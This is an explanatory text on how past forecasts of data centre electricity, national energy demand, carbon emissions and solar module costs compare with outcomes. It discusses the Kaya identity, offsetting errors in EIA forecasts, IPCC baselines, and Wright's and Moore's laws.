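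Virtualisation saves electricity because an idle server still draws power. In LBNL's model, an ordinary server draws about 30% of its maximum power when idle. A server that is busy 10% of the time therefore averages 37% of maximum power and uses 3.7 times as much electricity per unit of work as a fully busy one. If virtualisation keeps it busy half the time, that ratio falls to 1.3, which cuts electricity per unit of work by a factor of 2.8. Keeping it fully busy would cut it by only another factor of 1.3, and operators need some spare capacity for busy hours.

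Chip efficiency is the only source of energy savings that engineers can keep improving for many years, but it has improved more slowly since chip voltages stopped falling in the mid-2000s.

Koomey and his co-authors estimated only that the remaining savings could hold electricity use roughly constant through the next doubling of demand after 2018, if companies and governments kept pushing for efficiency. Compute instances doubled every three years from 2010 to 2018, so at that pace the estimate covered the period to about 2021. Masanet and Lei also warned that AI in particular might outpace efficiency gains later in the decade. In an interview with UC Santa Barbara, Masanet said that projections of computing's electricity use are not accurate beyond a few years.

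### How flat forecasts became too low

Forecasts that extended the plateau without those conditions were too low, the opposite error to Andrae and Edler's. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2016) expected US data centres to use about 73 TWh in 2020, only 4% more than in 2014. Extending the trend in the *Science* figures gave about 210 TWh for data centres worldwide in 2023.

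Data centre electricity use in the United States stayed near 60 TWh from 2014 to 2016 and began to rise around 2017 (Mytton, *Data center energy and AI in 2025*, 2025). LBNL's latest estimate for 2024 is 192 TWh, about three times the 2016 level. The IEA found that world use grew 12% a year over the five years to 2024, when it reached 1.5% of all electricity (The Star, *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030*, 2025). Working back from the IEA's later figures gives roughly 415 TWh for 2024 and 370 TWh for 2023. The flat extrapolation for 2023 was therefore too low by a factor of about 1.8, though some of the gap may come from differences in what the two estimates count.

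The rise started well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in the update to LBNL's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, attribute the growth from 2018 to 2024 to both AI servers and ordinary ones. The number of servers in US data centres nearly doubled, from 16.3 million to 30.9 million, and 4.2 million of the 2024 total contained AI chips. Fitting more work onto each server no longer held the number down as it had between 2010 and 2018, when the number of servers worldwide grew only 30%. PUE improved from 1.55 to 1.45, which saved 6%, compared with 25% worldwide in the earlier period.

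AI servers also use much more electricity each than ordinary servers. In LBNL's main projection for 2030, 19 million AI servers draw an average of about 2.1 kilowatts each, roughly eight times the 260 watts drawn by each of the 29.6 million ordinary servers. AI servers would make up nearly 40% of all servers and use 84% of server electricity.

The new estimates rose quickly. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) projected that data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. Berkeley Lab's announcement of the report stressed how much the industry had changed since the 2016 study. The lab counted machines by much the same method in all three reports, so the method alone was not enough to make the 2016 forecast accurate. Counting machines gives a good estimate of current electricity use, but a forecast also depends on how many machines people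 will buy.

### Estimates for 2030

The IEA describes AI's electricity use as the result of three trends: efficiency, the number of users, and the kind of work they ask for. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the electricity needed for a given AI task has recently been falling at least tenfold a year. Answering every conventional web search with a short AI-generated text would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centre electricity use. But generating video, long chains of reasoning and agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity as a short answer.

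IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that electricity use in data centres built for AI grew 50% that year. If each task took a tenth as much electricity as a year before, these data centres must have done the equivalent of about 15 times as many tasks. The main AI companies reported three times as many active users, so work per user would have grown about fivefold. This calculation is rough because the same data centres also train models. A forecast that included the extra work but no efficiency gain would have predicted a 15-fold increase in electricity use, while one that included the efficiency gain but no extra work would have predicted a 90% fall.

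| Estimate | Area | Recent use | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 | United States | | about 430 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | United States | 192 TWh (2024) | 649 TWh (range 521–843) |
| EPRI, 2026 | United States | | about 390–800 TWh |
| IEA, 2026 | World | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh |

In their main projection, Smith and colleagues have data centers using 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, up from 4.7% in 2024. They multiply the number of machines by the average power of each and then by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total energy use to that of its computing equipment. Their widest range sets every uncertain input to its highest or lowest value at once, though they think the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The most important input is how much electricity AI servers use while waiting for requests. Raising their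 idle power from 20% to 30% of maximum, and their average workload from 20% to 30%, adds 133 TWh.

Reliable data on that input are scarce. The 2024 report assumed that servers answering users' requests ran at 40% of capacity. Industry experts then told the researchers that 20% was more realistic, because operators need enough machines for the busiest hours. Analysts have also cut their forecasts of AI chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half, while raising their forecasts of revenue, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips. These large changes in the factors offset each other, so LBNL's projection for 2028 is 464 TWh, in the middle of its earlier range.

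The projections for the world and the United States are hard to reconcile. LBNL's estimates put US data centres at about 234 TWh in 2025, or 48% of the IEA's world total, rising to 68% by 2030. The US figure may be somewhat high, because LBNL's reference case assumes that every custom AI chip made for companies such as Google goes to the United States, although Google also runs them abroad. The IEA's total could also be low. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute funded by electricity companies, gives a range for 2030 that is 60% above its previous scenarios.

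Even the current electricity use of data centres is uncertain. McCarthy (2026), a journalist at Canary Media, reports an Energy Institute estimate that US data centres used nearly 313 TWh in 2025, a third more than LBNL's figure for the same year. The Energy Institute puts the US share at just under 40% of the world total, which implies nearly 800 TWh worldwide, compared with the IEA's estimate of 485 TWh. The definitions may differ, since LBNL leaves out cryptocurrency mining, but the gap is larger than some of the growth forecasters are trying to predict.

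The IEA considers shortages of chips and grid power, which Smith and colleagues do not model. It expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Despite booming investment, it has kept its world projection for 2030 close to the one it made in 2025, because these bottlenecks make faster growth less likely in the next few years. It thinks its forecast could more easily be too low after 2030, once suppliers have had time to expand.

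## National energy demand and carbon emissions

Forecasts of a whole country's energy use have the same form as Andrae and Edler's forecast of data centre electricity, which multiplied activity by the energy each unit of activity needs. For a country, the usual measure of activity is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produces in a year:

energy use = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP.

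Energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP, and the other factors in these forecasts change by only a few percent a year, far more slowly than those in computing. Energy forecasts have also appeared regularly for decades, so researchers can measure typical errors instead of judging a few famous cases.

### The Kaya identity

The Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya extended the formula to carbon dioxide (CO₂) by adding carbon intensity, the CO₂ released per unit of energy:

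CO₂ emissions = population × (GDP / population) × (energy / GDP) × (CO₂ / energy).

The Kaya identity holds for any values of its factors because population, GDP and energy each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, and therefore cancel out. The growth rates of the factors add up to the growth rate of emissions. The long-run figures in the table come from the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research, and those for 1970–2004 come from its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007).

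| Growth per year | Since the mid-1800s | 1970–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1% | 1.6% |
| GDP per person | 2% | 1.8% |
| Energy intensity | −1% | −1.2% |
| Carbon intensity | −0.3% | −0.2% |
| CO₂ emissions | 1.7% | 1.9% |

Like the parcel company's formula, the Kaya identity does not show how the total would change if one factor changed. *The Global Kaya Identity* (2014), a Stochastic Trend blog post by an IPCC chapter author, explains that a 1% rise in GDP per person raises emissions by 1% only if the other factors stay the same. If richer people buy more efficient equipment and energy intensity falls by 0.4% as a result, emissions rise by about 0.6%.

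The IPCC warned in 2000 that the four factors are neither fundamental causes nor generally independent of each other. New knowledge raises incomes and also changes the amount of energy needed for production, while education and income affect birth rates. Using world averages can also cause errors, because emissions per person vary. Suppose that a billion people emit ten tonnes each and three billion emit one tonne each, for an average of 3.25 tonnes. If the lower-emitting group grows by a billion people, emissions rise by one billion tonnes, but multiplying the extra population by the world average gives 3.25 billion.

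### Forecasts of US energy use in 2000

Many forecasters in the 1970s chose 2000 as their end date because it was a round number. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compares their forecasts with actual US energy use that year, about 103 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). This was at the very bottom of the range of dozens of forecasts in a government review. The table shows four forecasts that the paper discusses individually.

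| Forecast | Year made | Forecast for 2000 (exajoules) | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, a research institute | 1963 | 141 | 1.4 |
| Dupree and West, for the US government | 1972 | 201 | 2.0 |
| Dupree's revision | 1975 | 172 | 1.7 |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | 1.6 |

Dupree and West assumed that energy use would keep growing at 3.6% a year, in step with GDP, as it had for two decades. Actual growth, calculated from their figures, averaged about 1.1%, so after 28 years their forecast was about twice actual use. This error was much smaller than that of the internet traffic forecast, which was at least 7,000 times too high after five years. But utilities had ordered power plants to meet the expected demand, and they cancelled many of them.

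The physicist Chauncey Starr forecast energy demand by multiplying national income by energy use per unit of income. He assumed that income would keep growing as it had since the Second World War and that energy use would keep its old relationship to income. Oil prices jumped in 1973, when Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States, and again in 1979. Economic growth slowed, and energy use per unit of income began to fall. Starr's forecast was too high on both factors, so the errors compounded.

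Starr also overlooked that the share of US energy used to make electricity could not keep growing exponentially. It had been growing by 2.6% a year, and he extended this trend to about 50% in 2000. The actual share was 33%. Power plants would have used all of the country's energy by about 2027 if his trend had continued.

Forecasters could anticipate limits on demand growth by looking at what people used energy for. By the late 1970s, nearly every home in California's Sacramento valley had air conditioning, so the state's energy commission concluded that electricity demand for cooling had little room to grow and correctly forecast a slowdown. The conclusion could still have been wrong if people had built much larger houses or kept them colder.

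Amory Lovins made the closest forecast of total US energy use in 2000, and his figure was almost exactly right. He argued in 1976 that the country could choose a path of high efficiency and renewable energy. But in his scenario energy use was falling by 2000, while actual use grew 1.7% a year during the 1990s, and he assumed no nuclear power and far more renewable energy than the country had. He also meant the scenario as an argument about what was possible, so Craig and colleagues don't treat its accuracy as proof of a better forecasting method.

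### The end of steady growth in electricity

Electricity demand had grown even more steadily than total energy use. In the 1950s, the United Nations forecast world demand of 5,000 TWh in 1975 and 19,000 TWh in 2000. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), the 1975 forecast was 7% too low and the 2000 forecast almost 49% too high. The United Nations had expected annual growth to slow after 1975 from more than 7% to about 5.5%, but it slowed to about 3.5%.

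US electricity demand often grew by more than 5% a year from the 1950s through the 1970s, then by 2–3% a year in the 1980s and 1990s, according to government data reported by Utility Dive. In the late 1970s, some utility groups forecast growth of about 6% a year for the next decade. Actual growth was about half that, according to NREL, the US government's renewable energy laboratory. If demand grew by 3% a year, a 6% forecast would have been about a third too high by the end of the decade.

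The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) began publishing annual forecasts in 1974. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) reports that these forecasts were too high and that NERC lowered the growth rate every year. NERC adjusted slowly, so each new forecast repeated part of the previous error.

National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* examined the forecasts from 1974 to 1983 and suggested two reasons they were too high. Forecasters did not expect economic growth to slow. They also expected high electricity prices to be temporary, or underestimated how much customers would cut back in response.

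### How prices, income and efficiency affect each other

Price can change both income and energy intensity, though it does not appear in the identity. The jump in oil prices in the 1970s slowed the economy. It also gave people a reason to insulate homes and buy more efficient machines, and governments a reason to set efficiency standards. A forecaster who extended the income and intensity trends separately could not represent a single event that changed both.

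Economists tried to include these links by estimating elasticities, the percentage change in demand that follows a 1% change in price or income. In *The Econometric Approach to Electricity Supply and Demand*, Asbury found that a 1% rise in price cuts electricity demand by more than 1% (price-elastic demand), while a 1% rise in income raises it by less than 1% (income-inelastic demand). If so, energy intensity falls as people get richer, even when prices stay the same.

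Elasticities were hard to measure because people respond to prices over many years. When fuel prices rise, drivers can immediately drive less, but they replace their cars much later. A National Academies study found that the American response to the 1973–74 price rise fitted two very different assumptions equally well: that demand responds weakly but quickly, or strongly but slowly. The resulting forecasts for 2010 differed almost twofold.

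The estimates also changed with the period studied. *Are Price & Income Elasticities of Demand Constant*, a study of the United Kingdom, reports that elasticities from before 1974 could not explain the response to the price rises of the 1970s. Estimates that included the years of high prices then failed in the mid-1980s, when prices fell but demand kept growing slowly. One likely reason is that people who have insulated a house don't remove the insulation when fuel gets cheaper.

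Hudson and Jorgenson's 1979 energy forecast for 2000 was more than 60% too high, even though they assumed prices close to that year's averages, about $25 a barrel for oil and about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. Sanstad, Koomey and Laitner, cited by Craig and colleagues, found that 1980 models of this type gave the right total for 2000 only with prices several times higher than the actual ones. Sanstad and colleagues say the models erred because they left out technological change that responds to events. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers and regulators found ways to save energy that were not reflected in past responses to price.

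### Accurate totals from inaccurate factors

Official US energy forecasts improved greatly between 1978 and the early 1980s, as the effects of the oil crises faded, and their totals were fairly accurate over the next two decades. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, has published its *Annual Energy Outlook* almost every year since 1982. In *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, O'Neill and Desai (2003) compared the main forecast in each edition from 1982 to 2002 with what happened. For each number of years ahead, they averaged the size of the errors, whether too high or too low.

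| Years ahead | Energy use | GDP and energy intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 | up to about 2% | about 3–7% each |
| 10–13 | about 3–4% | about 10–20% each |

On average, forecasts for ten or more years ahead were more than 15% too high for GDP and more than 15% too low for energy intensity. Errors of 15% in opposite directions leave the product, energy demand, only 2% too low. These averages come from few forecasts, and only one reached 14 or 15 years ahead.

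Some of this cancelling follows from the definition of energy intensity as energy use divided by GDP. If a forecaster gets energy use right and GDP too high, intensity must come out too low. Statisticians also revise past GDP estimates. One change of method raised estimated US GDP for 2005 by 3.7%, according to a later EIA review. That revision alone lowered measured energy intensity by more than the typical error in short-range energy forecasts.

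O'Neill and Desai argue that division alone does not explain the long-range errors, because the EIA's model used GDP to calculate energy demand. An outside consulting firm supplied the GDP forecasts, which were too optimistic, and demand in the model rose too little for that much income. They suggest that the model may have linked demand too weakly to income, assumed too much progress in efficiency, or used prices that were too high. Sakva (2005), in *Evaluation of errors in national energy forecasts*, found errors of up to 250% in price forecasts.

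Correcting only one factor could therefore make the total less accurate. If a GDP forecast is 15% too high and the intensity forecast is 15% too low, replacing GDP with the true figure would raise the error in energy use from 2% to 15%. The error would grow less if the forecaster reran the whole model, because energy intensity would adjust too. If energy use in the model grows half as fast as GDP, lowering GDP to the true figure would cut the energy forecast by about 7%.

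Errors also cancel between sectors. Winebrake and Sakva (2006), in *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, studied five-year forecasts that the EIA made between 1982 and 1998. The average error for total energy use was 0.1%, but forecasts for industry were 5.9% too high on average and those for transport 4.5% too low. The 0.1% average also understates the typical error, because high forecasts in some years cancel low ones in others. O'Neill and Desai, who ignored whether forecasts were too high or too low, found a typical error of about 2%.

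Neither study found that forecasts improved after 1982, even though the EIA introduced a more detailed model in 1994. Many of the errors were persistent, which should have made them easier to reduce than random errors. *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand* reports that errors for 14 combinations of fuel and sector mostly kept the same direction over time and reached 7% a year.

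A forecast that was right because errors cancelled can still help a power company decide how much fuel to buy, since the company needs only total demand. But some decisions depend on the individual factors. In 2002 the US government set a goal of cutting greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP by 18% in ten years. To judge how hard that would be, officials needed a forecast of energy intensity, and the typical ten-year error in such forecasts was nearly as large as the goal.

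Errors that cancel for a while may later stop cancelling. Resources for the Future's 1963 energy forecast was about right for 1980, because it underestimated growth in the 1960s and overestimated it in the 1970s. Its figure for 2000 was 37% too high. Its lead author, Hans Landsberg, reviewed the forecast in 1985 and found that accurate figures almost always came from large errors that offset each other. He warned that forecasters cannot "bank on offsetting errors", because errors can also compound, as Starr's did.

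### Emissions scenarios and what happened

Climate researchers use scenarios that extend the Kaya factors to 2100. Baseline scenarios leave out climate policies, and researchers compare them with other scenarios to estimate what policies could achieve. *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) compared the observed growth of each factor from 2005 to 2017 with its growth in the baselines from two collections, one for the IPCC's fifth assessment report and a newer one for its sixth. The scenarios gave figures for 2020 but not 2017, so the paper used their average growth from 2005 to 2020.

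Emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83% of the older baselines and 73% of the newer ones.

| Factor | Baselines compared with 2005–2017 |
|---|---|
| Population | Close |
| GDP per person | Too high; the main cause of the error |
| Energy intensity | Close for the world, wrong for several regions |
| Carbon intensity | Slightly too high in most regions |

In developing regions outside Asia, the baselines overestimated growth in GDP per person by roughly one to three percentage points a year. An error of two points a year makes forecast income 27% too high after 12 years. The 2008–09 recession explains nearly all of the error in rich countries and a significant part of it in the former Soviet Union. It explains little of the error in other regions, where the likely causes include the Syrian civil war and Venezuela's economic crisis.

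The close match on energy intensity also hides offsetting errors. The baselines put intensity too high in rich countries and too low in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Burgess and colleagues suggest that energy-intensive factories moved from richer to poorer countries. Overestimating GDP also lowers projected intensity, which is energy use divided by GDP. Unlike in the EIA's forecasts, errors in world energy intensity did not cancel the error in income, so the income error carried through to emissions.

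The baselines were not independent of one another either. The newer set took its growth rates before 2018 largely from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose forecasts have tended to be too high, partly because they underestimate recessions. The IEA also used IMF forecasts, so its agreement with the baselines on future income is weak evidence that either is right.

Burgess and colleagues expect carbon intensity to become a larger source of error in the years to 2040. High-emission baselines assume that coal use per person will rise several-fold by 2100, while the IEA's 2019 projections showed it falling. Those baselines also overestimated the cost of solar power relative to coal. Income might still catch up with the baselines by 2100 if growth is strong, but Burgess and colleagues think it unlikely by 2040.

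Defenders of scenarios usually say that they are not forecasts. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) assigned no probabilities to its scenarios and did not prefer any of them, arguing that researchers knew too little about how the factors interact to calculate probabilities. On this view, a scenario that doesn't happen has not failed, because its purpose is to explore what could follow from a set of assumptions. Baselines also leave out climate policies that governments have since adopted, so those policies may explain some of the gap in carbon intensity.

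This defence works for scenarios that researchers use to explore extremes, and Burgess and colleagues accept it for that purpose. It is weaker when a scenario serves as the reference for policy. The US National Climate Assessment of 2018 and an IPCC report on the oceans in 2019 both emphasised RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario, as a reference for comparison with lower ones, though neither called it "business as usual". If researchers estimate the benefit of cutting emissions by subtracting a low scenario from a high one, the result depends on how likely the high one is. Climate policy also can't explain why the scenarios were close on population but too high on income, since few people argue that it slowed growth in developing countries by one to three percentage points a year.

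## Solar power: falling costs and growing installation

The high-emission baselines that Burgess and colleagues examined overestimated the cost of solar power relative to coal, and most other energy models made the same mistake. Solar photovoltaic modules, the panels that turn sunlight into electricity, cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, according to Farmer and Lafond. A module's watts are the power it produces in full sunlight. The number installed each year is a product of two factors:

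watts installed = money spent on modules × watts per dollar.

Forecasters could extend each factor separately, as they did for computing, but the fall in module costs probably depends in part on how many modules factories have already made.

### Wright's law and Sahal's observation

In 1936, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how aeroplanes became cheaper to build as factories built more of them. Wright's law, also called the learning curve or experience curve, can be written as

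cost = B × Z^(−w).

Z is total production to date, B is a constant, and w sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of Z multiplies cost by 2^(−w). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* estimates a w of 0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling cuts their cost by 23%.

Under the general form of Moore's law, by contrast, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. In 1979, Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws give the same result if production grows exponentially. Suppose that cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, so that Z = Z₀ × e^(rt) after t years. Putting this into Wright's law gives

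cost = B × Z₀^(−w) × e^(−wrt).

Cost therefore falls exponentially over time, at the rate w × r. For solar modules, r is 0.318, so cumulative production grows 37% a year and doubles every 2.2 years. With w at 0.38, w × r is 0.121, so cost falls 11.4% a year, which matches the measured trend. The learning curve and the yearly trend describe the same process, so fitting both gives a forecaster only one piece of evidence.

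The two laws make different predictions when growth changes. The table starts from the solar trends and shows what happens over ten years if spending on modules stops growing today.

| Case | Money spent per year | Watts per dollar | Watts installed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 7.2× | 3.4× | 24× |
| Spending stops growing, cost follows Moore's law | 1× | 3.4× | 3.4× |
| Spending stops growing, cost follows Wright's law | 1× | about 2× | about 2× |

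If spending on solar power stops growing, Moore's law implies that watts per dollar will keep growing as fast as before, because it treats the fall in cost as independent of spending. Wright's law ties cost to cumulative production, which would take longer to double, so the fall in cost would slow too.

### Testing the two laws

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics, energy and beer. They fitted each formula to data up to a past year, then measured its errors in forecasting later costs. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law was only slightly worse, mainly over long periods. A formula based on yearly instead of cumulative production did worse over short periods. Another, which combined Wright's and Moore's laws, fitted past data well but forecast so badly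 that they dropped it from the comparison. When production grows exponentially, it is impossible to tell from the data how much of the fall in cost each law explains.

Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. For every formula, the square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 for each extra year forecast ahead.

The results were close because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Cumulative production also grows more smoothly than yearly production, since one bad year changes the total only a little. Nagy and colleagues note that telling the two laws apart would take more cases in which production did not grow exponentially. The tests also made Wright's law look more useful than it would be in practice, because they used the actual later production. A forecaster would have to predict production too,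 which adds another source of error.

Farmer and Lafond used 6,391 forecasts, made up to 20 years ahead, to test how errors grow. Years of unusually fast or slow progress tended to cluster, which made the average squared error about twice as large as it would be if each year's shock were independent. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast beyond about 11 years ahead. The study had excluded 13 of its original 66 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because they showed no significant improvement. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to exclude nuclear power, so the errors are probably smaller than those real forecasters would have made.

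The ranges below come from applying Farmer and Lafond's formula to solar modules, using 33 yearly price changes up to 2013. The price has about a two-in-three chance of being within each range.

| Year | Middle forecast (2013 dollars per watt) | Range | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.64–0.86 | 1.2× |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.31–0.80 | 1.6× |
| 2024 | $0.27 | $0.13–0.59 | 2.2× |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05–0.42 | 2.8× |

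"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" (2016) estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Technologies that improve faster also tend to have more volatile costs, which makes those costs harder to forecast precisely.

### Why modules became cheaper

Wright's law doesn't explain why cost falls. Cost may fall because workers and engineers learn by making modules, or because larger factories spread their fixed costs over more of them. Lower cost can also raise production, because cheaper modules attract more buyers. If cost fell for reasons unrelated to production and buyers responded by buying more, the data would still show a learning curve, but paying for extra production would not lower the cost.

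Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, tried to separate the causes. They began with the physical quantities that determine a module's cost. In simplified form,

cost per watt = cost per square metre ÷ watts per square metre.

A solar module's cost per square metre depends on things like the price of silicon, how much silicon the module uses and the size of the factory. Its power per square metre depends on efficiency, the share of sunlight that the module turns into electricity. Doubling efficiency halves the cost per watt if the cost per square metre stays the same.

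Kavlak and colleagues found that higher efficiency was the largest physical cause of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012, but accounted for only about a quarter of it. Research and development, by governments and companies, did the most to bring about the physical changes over the whole period, though economies of scale became almost as important after 2001. Learning by doing, the usual explanation for Wright's law, contributed less than either.

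They also found that government policies that helped solar markets grow had played a critical role in lowering costs, MIT News reported. Larger markets gave companies a reason to build bigger factories and do more research. This supports the causal reading of Wright's law for the years since 2001. The evidence is weaker for earlier decades, when public research could lower costs without much production.

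The causes of the falling cost also have different limits. Ordinary silicon cells cannot turn more than about 29% of sunlight into electricity, and good modules already reach about 22%. Higher efficiency alone could cut the cost per watt by at most about another quarter, unless manufacturers add a second light-absorbing material. The steady fall in cost since 1980 had several causes whose importance changed over time, like the growth in components per chip that Moore split into factors.

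### Experts and energy models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws. It tested forecasts from several past years against actual costs in 2019. The forecasts from the two laws were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs more often. But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. For 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than those from the laws.

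Experts may help produce better forecasts if researchers ask them about a technology's characteristics instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert et al., 2024) describes a method that uses experts' ratings of how complex a technology's parts are, and how much each project must customise them, to estimate how fast its cost should fall with production. For solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power (which uses mirrors), 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

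The large models that inform climate policy did much worse. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of installing solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Compounded over ten years, the average projection gives a 23% fall in cost, and the actual rate gives about 80%.

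Many of these models include Wright's law, so lower costs lead to more installation, which lowers costs again. Many also assume that investors know all future costs. Without restrictions, solar in these models can take over faster than anyone could build it, so modellers limit how fast installation can grow and set a minimum cost.

Way and colleagues compared past floors with the actual cost of installed systems, in 2020 dollars:

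| Model and year | Floor (dollars per kilowatt) | Average actual cost that year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESSAGE, 1997 | 1,784 | 17,038 | Cost fell below the floor by 2016 |
| TIMES-G5, 2009 | 3,123 | 5,112 | Cost fell below the floor by 2012 |
| POLES, 2014 | 2,626 | 2,393 | Cost was already below the floor |
| GCAM, 2017 | 1,995 | 1,432 | Cost was already below the floor |

They know of no empirical evidence for such floors. A limit on the speed of installation is easier to defend, because factories, grids and installers take time to expand, but nobody knows where to set it. Both kinds of limit push forecasts towards higher costs and less solar power. Many projections for solar and batteries are still too pessimistic, according to *Clean technology cost projections*.

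### The International Energy Agency's projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes its *World Energy Outlook* every year. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares the IEA's projections of yearly solar installation with what happened. The IEA's main scenario projected that yearly installation would stay near the latest recorded level. Each year the IEA raised the starting point to match the new data, but again projected nearly flat installation.

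The table compares two projections with approximate outcomes. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. The Pulse news site reported the first projection, and the second comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

| Date | IEA projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 50 GW a year from 2016, then a decline | About 75 GW in 2016 and 100 GW in 2017 |
| Late 2018 | A steady decline to 90 GW a year by 2035 | Almost 600 GW in 2024 |

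Underestimating installation also leads to overestimating cost. The world had about 500 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year would have brought it to 1,100 GW by the end of 2024, but actual capacity reached about 2,200 GW, twice as much. Under Wright's law, the flat projection would therefore overestimate the cost of modules by about 30%. A model that uses this higher cost to predict how much solar people will buy would then underestimate installation again.

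The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its main scenario, once called New Policies and later Stated Policies, describes what would follow from the policies that governments have adopted or announced. Governments kept adding support for solar, so the scenario's solar projections would be too low even if its other assumptions were right. The IPCC defends its emissions scenarios in a similar way.

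Missing policies explain only part of the gap. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports on a study of the outlooks published from 1993 to 2022, which found that even the scenarios most favourable to renewables vastly underestimated solar growth. The same outlooks were largely accurate on total energy demand. If missing policies explained the whole gap, the scenarios with the strongest policies should have come much closer to actual solar growth.

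This defence doesn't apply so easily to the IEA's five-year forecast, which covers all renewable energy. In 2022, the IEA raised that forecast by 424 GW. The new figure was 28% above the previous year's and 76% above the one from two years earlier, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*.

### How the trend forecasts did

Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law and data up to 2009 to forecast that solar electricity for homes would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. They estimated that large solar farms cost about two thirds as much, which implies 4 cents. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) put the actual world average for large farms in 2020 at 5.7 cents. The implied forecast was about 30% too low, but the actual cost was well within the forecast range.

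Way and colleagues forecast costs only for a given amount of installation. Their method starts from IRENA's 2020 figure of $57 per megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours) and uses a w of 0.319, so each doubling of all the solar electricity ever generated cuts its cost by 20%. That total grew about 2.6-fold between the end of 2020 and the end of 2024. Wright's law gives a cost of about $42 in 2020 dollars, or roughly $50 in 2024 dollars. IRENA's 2024 figure was $43, so the forecast was about 15% too high. This is a good result, but it covers only four years and uses the actual growth in generation rather than a forecast of it.

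Their installation scenarios are harder to grade because they were not presented as forecasts. In the Fast Transition scenario, solar keeps growing for about a decade at somewhat less than the 44% a year of the previous 30 years. In the No Transition scenario, it grows very slowly. Solar generation actually grew about 26% a year from 2020 to 2024, much faster than in No Transition, but extending the 44% trend would have overestimated 2024 generation by about 70%.

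Solar energy has also grown more slowly than in an older extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing 42.5% a year. They presented this as a simple extrapolation and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. Solar energy grew about 16-fold over the 11 years to 2024, while growth of 42.5% a year would have multiplied it by 49. In 2024, solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, or about 3% of its energy. It would have to grow about sevenfold by 2027 to supply 20% of the world's energy.

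The price forecast erred in the opposite direction. Modules sold for about 10 cents per watt in 2024, or 7.5 cents in 2013 dollars, while the middle forecast was 27 cents. Under the model, a price that low had only about a one-in-twenty chance. Part of the fall came from Chinese manufacturers selling at a loss after building far more factories than the market needed, so prices may have fallen further than costs.

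Multiplying the two trends to forecast yearly spending on modules would have given a figure about 11 times too high, because the forecast of installation would have been about three times too high and the forecast of price 3.6 times too high. Based on Wright's law alone, a forecaster would expect the price to be underestimated if installation was overestimated.

### Grids and midday prices

Installation growth now depends less on module costs than on what happens to the electricity. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* attributes the difficulty of projecting the spread of small-scale technologies such as rooftop solar partly to non-technical factors that vary by country.

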